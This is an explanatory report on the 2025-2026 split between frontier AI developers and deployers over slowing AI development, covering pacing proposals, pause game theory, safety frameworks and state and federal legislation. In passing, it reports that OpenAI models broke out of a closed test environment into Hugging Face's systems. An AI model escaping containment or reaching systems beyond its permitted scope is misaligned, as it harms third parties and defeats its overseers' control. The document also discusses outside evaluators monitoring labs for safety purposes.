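# How frontier AI developers and AI deployers differ on slowing development, 2025 to 2026

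## Who develops, who deploys, and what slowing down can mean

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Many more buy access to those models, use them at work or build products on them. During 2025 and 2026 the two groups asked governments, and each other, for different things. By late November 2026 the heads of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were publicly calling for slower progress, and both companies had postponed some of their own training. Many of their customers plan around the next model arriving on time. Some of the largest companies belong to both groups, and "slowing down" can mean anything from a late product launch to the end of a research program, so it is too early to call this a quarrel between builders and users, though it may prove to be one.

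### Developers, deployers and suppliers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The usual American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A deployer is a company that uses AI models in its own work or products, whether or not it trained them. Examples include a hospital that uses a model to transcribe consultations and a startup whose app consists mostly of calls to Claude. Suppliers, of which Nvidia is the best known, sell developers chips or computing power.

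The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, draws the lines a little differently, separating "providers" from "deployers". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. So a software firm that buys a model, builds it into a product and sells it under its own brand is a provider in EU law, even though it is a deployer in the ordinary sense given above. The Act calls such a firm a "downstream provider", a term that also covers firms that trained the model themselves.

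The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the provider of a model and the provider of a system can be different companies, with duties at both levels. Under Commission guidance of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only in certain cases. According to *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a guide to the Act by the New Zealand agency Callaghan Innovation, companies that only use a general-purpose model have no specific duties toward it but benefit from what the provider must disclose. The Act's list of "operators" does not include chipmakers.

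California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill, reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses "deploy" differently from the European law. In California, it means making a model available to third parties, so the company that deploys a model is normally its developer, and the definition does not cover the developer's customers.

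A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as models improve. EU legislators defined "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models at the time, so the category changes as those models do. California's category does not update automatically, but the legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

Neither set of definitions sorts whole companies into boxes, as five well-known firms show.

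- **Microsoft** sells Copilot, for which Callaghan Innovation lists it as a provider beside OpenAI. It also trains models of its own, owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents computing power to it.
- **Google** trains the Gemini models, puts them into its search engine and office software, and rents out computing power, including to Anthropic, on chips of its own design.
- **Meta** trains models and runs them inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.
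- **Salesforce** is closer to a pure deployer. Its AI agents for sales and customer service rely heavily on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though its researchers train smaller ones.
- **Palantir** builds other companies' models into software for governments and businesses, and does not compete to train frontier models.

In EU terms, Salesforce and Palantir are downstream providers, and their customers are the deployers. "Developer" and "deployer" are therefore best understood as describing a company's role in a given question. Google's position on a regulation is easier to interpret if we know which of its businesses the rules would burden.

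### From a late launch to a halt

The mildest way to slow down is to delay a release. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the US government imposed several such delays in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. While a model is kept from customers in this way, its developer can still use it to write code and run experiments.

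A stronger measure makes further training wait for safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed this on November 30, 2026. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because the requirement wouldn't slow developers who can meet it quickly. Its effect depends on who judges the safeguards and what marks the threshold.

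One candidate for the marker is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has real drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a cap on loss alone would presumably not limit how much of that training a developer could do.

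Pacing means that a developer keeps advancing capabilities, but more slowly than it could, so that safety work keeps up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did much to popularize the word. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman has also said pacing does not mean stopping innovation. The 1,200 or more AI company employees who signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for less than Amodei described. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, and Nolan notes that they did not ask any company to slow down then.

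Slowing down can also mean a conditional pause, in which a developer temporarily stops training more capable models provided that rivals verifiably stop too. According to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a temporary pause or slowdown at the frontier could give governments and researchers more time. They also warned that checking compliance would be harder than in traditional arms control. In September, Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that, at a staff meeting, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

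The far end of the scale is a halt that does not depend on what others do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed something much closer to a halt in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. His proposal is hard to place on a single scale because the pause would begin unconditionally, but its continuation would depend on the talks and on China.

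How much development a company would stop is separate from the conditions under which it would stop. A *unilateral commitment* is a promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do, while a *conditional commitment* applies only if rivals verifiably hold back too. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks was modest and unilateral. A promise to stop all frontier training once every competitor agrees is conditional and sounds far more drastic, but it may never slow development.

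### Release, development and use

Slower release and slower development are easy to confuse, and the difference has grown as AI systems have taken over more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If a company uses its best model mainly to improve the next one, keeping that model from the public does little to slow development. Anthropic's other November measure was aimed at this process. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models.

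A model can also cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that one was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule that applies only once a model reaches the market would not have covered that prototype. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before they go on the market. California's SB 53 does address internal use, requiring large frontier developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from it. But the law only requires developers to publish, report and follow their own stated frameworks, and it does not limit how fast anyone may train.

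Lawmakers also have to decide whether to regulate AI models, their uses, or both. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, observed that some US states were considering bills on frontier models while others concentrated on particular applications, such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The EU's AI Act covers both models and uses, and European companies asked in 2025 for parts of it to be postponed. Rules on frontier models apply to only a few developers, while rules on automated hiring apply to every employer that uses it and to the firms that sell the software. Each group would probably prefer rules that apply to the other, though deployers may also want strict rules on models if these mean fewer unexpected problems in the products they buy.

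### What each role has at stake

Developers recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, according to Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduced in June. Each week of delay shortens that period. Amodei said that the gap between American frontier companies is usually a few months, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), so a six-week delay could use up a good part of a company's lead.

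Ball's argument, however, assumes that a week's delay shortens the profitable window because rivals keep working. If all developers waited, the window would move but need not shrink. It might even lengthen, since each model would stay near the frontier for longer. Developers could thus gain commercially from a slowdown that everyone joined, apart from any gain in safety, as critics have noticed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. These observations show that a call for restraint is weak evidence of willingness to lose money, though they don't show that the safety worries are insincere.

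Suppliers have the clearest interest in speed. Ball noted that the companies building data centers assume a worldwide market for American AI services, and that nobody spends $100 billion on a data center to serve a short list of approved customers.

Deployers want better models, steady access to them, low prices and clarity about who pays when something goes wrong. A slowdown would delay better models, which probably explains the unease among startup customers that Hornstein describes in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. It could also keep prices high for longer by easing the squeeze on developers' margins, which Ball laments but which lowers prices for customers. The effect on access is harder to predict. The weeks without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must have hurt any firm that had built on them, but an announced, gradual pace might suit deployers better than fast progress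 with sudden suspensions.

Liability matters because a deployer stands between the model and the person it harms. Amodei has proposed that AI companies be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage with approval. A deployer would still have to find out, perhaps in court, how much of the fault was its own.

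### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. Suppose two labs, A and B, each either pace or race. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured, and only rank the outcomes for each lab, with higher being better.

| | B paces | B races |
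|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. A unilateral commitment does not help. If A promises to pace no matter what, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing, so B races and A gets 1.

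If A promises to do whatever it can verify that B is doing, B can no longer reach the outcome worth 4, because A will race if B does. B then gets 3 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it does better by pacing. This is the case for conditional commitments, and it depends entirely on verification. If A has to take B's word, B can announce that it is pacing, race in secret and get 4.

Verification does not have to be perfect. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, and A starts racing as soon as they do. Cheating then gives B an average of 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, compared with a guaranteed 3 for honesty. B does better to be honest whenever *p* is above one half. If the prize for racing alone is 10 instead of 4, inspectors have to catch cheating more than seven times in eight. Inspection therefore has to be more reliable when labs believe a lead is more valuable. B also has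 to be able to check on A, because otherwise A would do better by breaking its promise once B has slowed down.

Amodei's main answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists things such a person could monitor: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. But the best evidence about a lab's pace is often what the lab least wants competitors to see. According to the nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, but a rival deciding whether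 to match Anthropic's pace would have to trust them without seeing most of the evidence behind them.

The example leaves out several things. There are more than two labs, and some are in China, so a promise to slow down only if everyone does gives each lab a veto. Labs face the same choice repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later and build trust. Governments can change the payoffs with fines. Labs also start from unequal positions, and the leader may value a shared slowdown more than a lab trying to catch up.

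The 4 for racing alone may be the most doubtful number in the table. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control over the future. A lab that means this and thinks the danger is close should not regard racing alone as the best result, since it would be exposed to the disaster along with everyone else. If the 4 is replaced with 2.5, pacing becomes the best reply to pacing, though racing is still the best reply to racing. Each lab then only needs to be confident that the other will slow down, which is much easier to arrange than a system of enforcement.

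Some behavior does not fit the original table. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic later postponed its own pretraining run. Neither waited for the other, and Lotz notes that both have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Perhaps they feared another incident more than losing a month. Amodei also argues that visible caution attracts recruits and pushes other companies to copy it, which would make pacing alone worth more than 1. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pursues this strategy while racing to superintelligence, and so draws competitors into that race.

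The table leaves out customers and suppliers. Two labs that agree to pace development get 3 each, but a startup may wait longer and pay more for its next model, and a chipmaker may lose orders. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into, might reasonably think it would benefit from the slower pace.

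## 2023 and 2024: the first pause letter and the first promises to stop

The first widely noticed call to slow AI development came from outside the companies that build it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. According to Fortune (2023), its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype.

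### A request for six months

The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signers also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. OpenAI had written that the most advanced labs might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and the signers said that point had come.

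Nobody had a direct measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, an approach that California legislators later adopted. They also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months. The pause would have let existing products stay on the market, so a firm that had built on GPT-4 would have lost only the prospect of a better model.

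The best-known signers were Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text, also signed, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, though pranksters had added some people to the early list without their consent. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but feared their competitors, another instance of the prisoner's dilemma. If the labs did want a pause, they didn't say so publicly. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment when the letter appeared, and days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*.

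### What happened in the six months

There was no pause. Gizmodo (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun, because OpenAI kept working on newer models while Meta and Amazon moved resources into the race. Deployers hurried too, and by October almost every business with some connection to technology was looking for a way to add a chatbot or an image generator to its products.

The political results were more substantial. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. In the same months, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and Britain prepared an international summit on frontier models. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused, since GPT-4 was also alarming people. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, thought the signers had hurt their own cause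 by implying that only they cared about humanity. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been a lot of talk but no new laws.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and announced it in July, before the letter's six months were over. This raised the separate suspicion that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up. The threshold would have suited him, because a company with no model could train up to GPT-4's level without breaking the pause.

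The more generous reading is that Musk meant what he signed. The proposal was for everyone to stop together, and once it had failed, his staying out of the industry would not have slowed anyone else. Fortune (2024), reporting his support for a California bill on frontier models, quoted a post in which he said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. The bill would presumably have applied to xAI, so his support is better evidence of sincerity than his signature, although it would also have applied to his competitors OpenAI and Google. Both readings may be partly true.

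### Whether there was anything to do with the time

In a September 2026 essay setting out his plan for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying alignment on them felt like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, whereas today's models give researchers plenty to study.

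The letter's supporters can answer that safety research was only part of the purpose. *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reports Tegmark saying, when the six months were up, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted to make people feel safe discussing one and to give policymakers a chance to catch up. Governments could have begun setting up auditors and tracking large computing clusters no matter how primitive the models were. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs were still asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, so an earlier start would have been useful.

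Amodei's objection is stronger on alignment research. He could add that rules written for the chatbots of 2023 might have suited the agents of 2026 poorly. But his objection doesn't refute the signers' argument in the letter for using the pause to build institutions.

### Anthropic's rule for stopping

As the six months ran out, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". Anthropic had done so two days earlier, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 19. The policy was an early safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Its graded levels were modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

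Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level came with two sets of safeguards. "Containment" measures, mostly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. "Deployment" measures had to be ready before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff. For example, Anthropic could deploy a level 3 model only if experts had tried hard to extract dangerous help from it and failed.

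The halt rule worked as follows.

1. Anthropic tests for the next level's capabilities whenever "effective compute" has grown fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique.
2. If a test gives a warning and the next level's containment measures are ready, Anthropic turns them on and continues training.
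3. If the measures are not ready, it pauses training and investigates. After a false alarm it designs better tests, updates the policy and resumes.
4. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
5. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and considers deleting them.

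Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, a test at 99 units finds nothing and the next one takes place at 396, which still leaves room to continue training while staff run the tests. The margin depends on the tests being reliable, though, and Anthropic admitted that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at a very early stage.

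Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during one. If a model already on sale turned out to be more dangerous than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and add safeguards for existing ones. Deployers were therefore more likely to get an upgrade late than to lose a working product.

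The commitment was unilateral, and Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The larger weakness was that Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted them and could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the promise that October, but the company dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

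### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul promises

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical for risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. It could release a model rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. If a model still rated high with safeguards, OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it, and if it still rated critical, OpenAI had to stop developing it.

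Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024, with thresholds that the company called critical capability levels. DeepMind's commitment was looser than Anthropic's. If a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company could pause development or release, or take other precautions, such as more precise tests.

That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI as well as the three that already had one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Most of the industry had therefore agreed to stop under some conditions, but each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking its promises. In a letter to California's governor in August, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that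 some companies still had no framework, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests.

### California's attempt to make it law

Anthropic was writing about the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have given such promises legal force. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits from 2026.

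The central provision would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from using such a model internally, except to train or evaluate it. The limit on internal use went further than the later SB 53, which only requires reports on internal use. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

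The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. Most deployers would have had no duties. A company that adapted someone else's model would have become a developer only if it spent more than $10 million on the computing to do so. The bill would have protected deployers in one respect, by voiding contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the law to its customers.

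### Who supported the bill

Frontier developers were split. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that national security was a federal matter and that the law would "slow the pace of innovation". Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected mainly to who would make and enforce the rules. Meta, which gave away the weights of its models, complained about standards that did not exist and unrealistic demands on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google and Microsoft also sent critical letters, according to Local News Matters (2024).

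Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill, but only after seeking to weaken it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists Anthropic's requests, which included abolishing a proposed new regulator, greatly limiting penalties imposed before any harm had occurred, and dropping the checks on buyers of computing power. Legislators largely granted the first two and kept the checks. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain. Musk endorsed the bill but said it was a tough call.

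Business groups mostly opposed the bill. In May, ten associations had objected to an earlier draft in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade group. They included technology lobbies, but also groups for advertisers, manufacturers and land title companies, whose members mostly use AI rather than train it. The associations wanted the state to regulate high-risk applications instead of the technology, and they wanted liability to rest with "the user who intended to do harm". Many of their own members were users, but the associations presumably had criminals in mind. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised a more obvious concern for deployers, which was that small businesses relied on open models and the bill might make those scarcer. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) shared the concern about open source.

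Most of the large developers and the main business lobbies opposed the bill, so developers and deployers were not yet on opposite sides. The exceptions among developers were Anthropic and Musk's xAI, which supported it. Trade associations are imperfect evidence of what deployers thought, because several also represent technology companies. Still, deployers had a real interest in protecting open models, which put many startups on the same side as Meta.

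Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or made critical decisions. The first objection has some force. The second is less convincing for the harms the bill addressed, because a model that can help build a weapon can do so even if most customers use it for low-risk tasks such as writing advertisements.

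Judging AI by its use, as Newsom preferred, would also move the burden of regulation toward deployers. In its letter, OpenAI had similarly named bias in hiring as a suitable subject for state rules, which would fall largely on employers and their software vendors. Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Wiener responded that companies trying to build extremely powerful AI still faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Fortune, 2024).

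## 2025: what frontier developers asked for

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector. He warned that China would benefit if American firms had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). State legislatures had 741 AI bills pending at the time. Many companies sent the administration requests for its AI Action Plan that spring, and OpenAI's was typical of what frontier developers wanted all year. These developers argued at length about who should regulate AI and how strictly, but seldom about how fast to develop it.

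### A ten-year freeze on state laws

Congress nearly gave the developers what they wanted. On May 22 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for 10 years. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the ban applied to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems, but not to laws that impose criminal penalties. The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) describes another exemption for general laws that treat AI like any other technology doing the same job. That exemption would presumably have protected a ban on discrimination in hiring, but not a law requiring audits of hiring software.

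The moratorium would have overridden existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, along with more than 1,000 pending bills. Many state laws dealt with particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes and automated decisions about people. Banks, insurers and hospitals that used AI therefore stood to gain from the moratorium, perhaps as much as the companies that trained the models. Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state laws.

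Most of the large developers supported the proposed 10-year freeze on state AI rules. At a Senate hearing in May, Altman told Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the idea, that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation". Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the measure the top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Companies mostly left the lobbying to trade associations such as INCOMPAS, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Investors and business users also supported the freeze. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Palmer Luckey, founder of the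 weapons maker Anduril, among the supporters.

Anthropic was the exception. On June 5 Amodei published an article in The New York Times opposing the moratorium as shortsighted and overbroad (Edwards, 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*). He wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). His argument rested on the speed of AI, but he did not ask anyone to slow it down. He wanted the law to be able to keep up, and proposed that Congress require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and manage the risks.

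*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that established firms tend to profit from regulation and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got what he asked for. This would be a good objection to a licensing system, but it is weaker against a duty to publish documents, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Anthropic still stood to gain, because it already published a safety framework and some of its rivals did not.

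In the Senate, the moratorium's supporters turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States could receive certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure only if they did not regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* describes a dispute between senators over whether the condition applied to $500 million in new funding or to an entire $42.45 billion program.

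Opposition came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Cruz tried to save the measure by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had a law against copying musicians' voices with AI. Their compromise would have cut the freeze to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided these laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on July 1.

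The margin exaggerates the defeat. Cruz voted for deletion after his deal collapsed, and he maintained that the compromise could have "passed easily", according to Brown and O'Brien (2025) in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The only senator who voted no, Thom Tillis, opposed the budget bill as a whole. In discussing the laws at stake, Blackburn talked about children and entertainers, and parents who blamed online products for their children's deaths were among those who lobbied the Senate. The developers lost this vote mostly because of concerns about how people use AI, and hardly at all because of fears about frontier models.

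By August OpenAI, Meta and Google were already pressing the White House and Congress again to block state rules, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A second attempt in Congress failed before the end of the year, and President Trump turned to an executive order in December. Before he signed it, the National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI itself had told the federal government in writing that preemption, meaning a federal override of state laws, "will require an act of Congress". Lawmakers took up preemption again in 2026.

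### Spending on elections

In August 2025, after the July vote, some of the moratorium's supporters launched Leading the Future to influence who would sit in the next Congress. The network was built around a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Fortune (2025) reported that its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, and that they planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians of both parties. The network wanted a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, describes as the industry's euphemism for preventing states from enforcing their AI laws.

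The super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025, including $50 million in equal shares from Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its network, which includes other super PACs and nonprofit groups, claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of the year. Federal filings account for about $51 million of this, and the nonprofits do not have to name their donors. Perplexity, whose AI search engine makes it closer to a deployer than most of the other donors, gave $100,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

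Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the money personally, but the network's aim matched what OpenAI had asked for in March. Fifteen months after the launch, he and Altman proposed limits on how capable AI should become. Funding the network and proposing those limits are compatible if he always wanted a single federal authority to set them, though in 2025 the network was more specific about the laws it wanted to stop than about any it wanted to pass.

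Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, who had written one of the first state laws on AI safety. In Texas it supported Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk. Meta set up political committees in 2025, including one for state races in California. A opposing network called Public First planned to help candidates of both parties who favored regulation. One of its founders, the former congressman Brad Carson, predicted that Leading the Future would fail despite its wealth because nearly everyone already has a view on AI.

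### California requires disclosure

While pressing for federal preemption, OpenAI also tried to influence California's rules. In an August 12 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) recommended that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already signed the European code, so the proposal would have let it comply in California without doing anything new. It also asked the state to spare smaller developers. PYMNTS described the letter as a change of strategy, since OpenAI had long wanted the federal government to set the rules.

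Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

- **Safety frameworks.** Large frontier developers have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. They must update it at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
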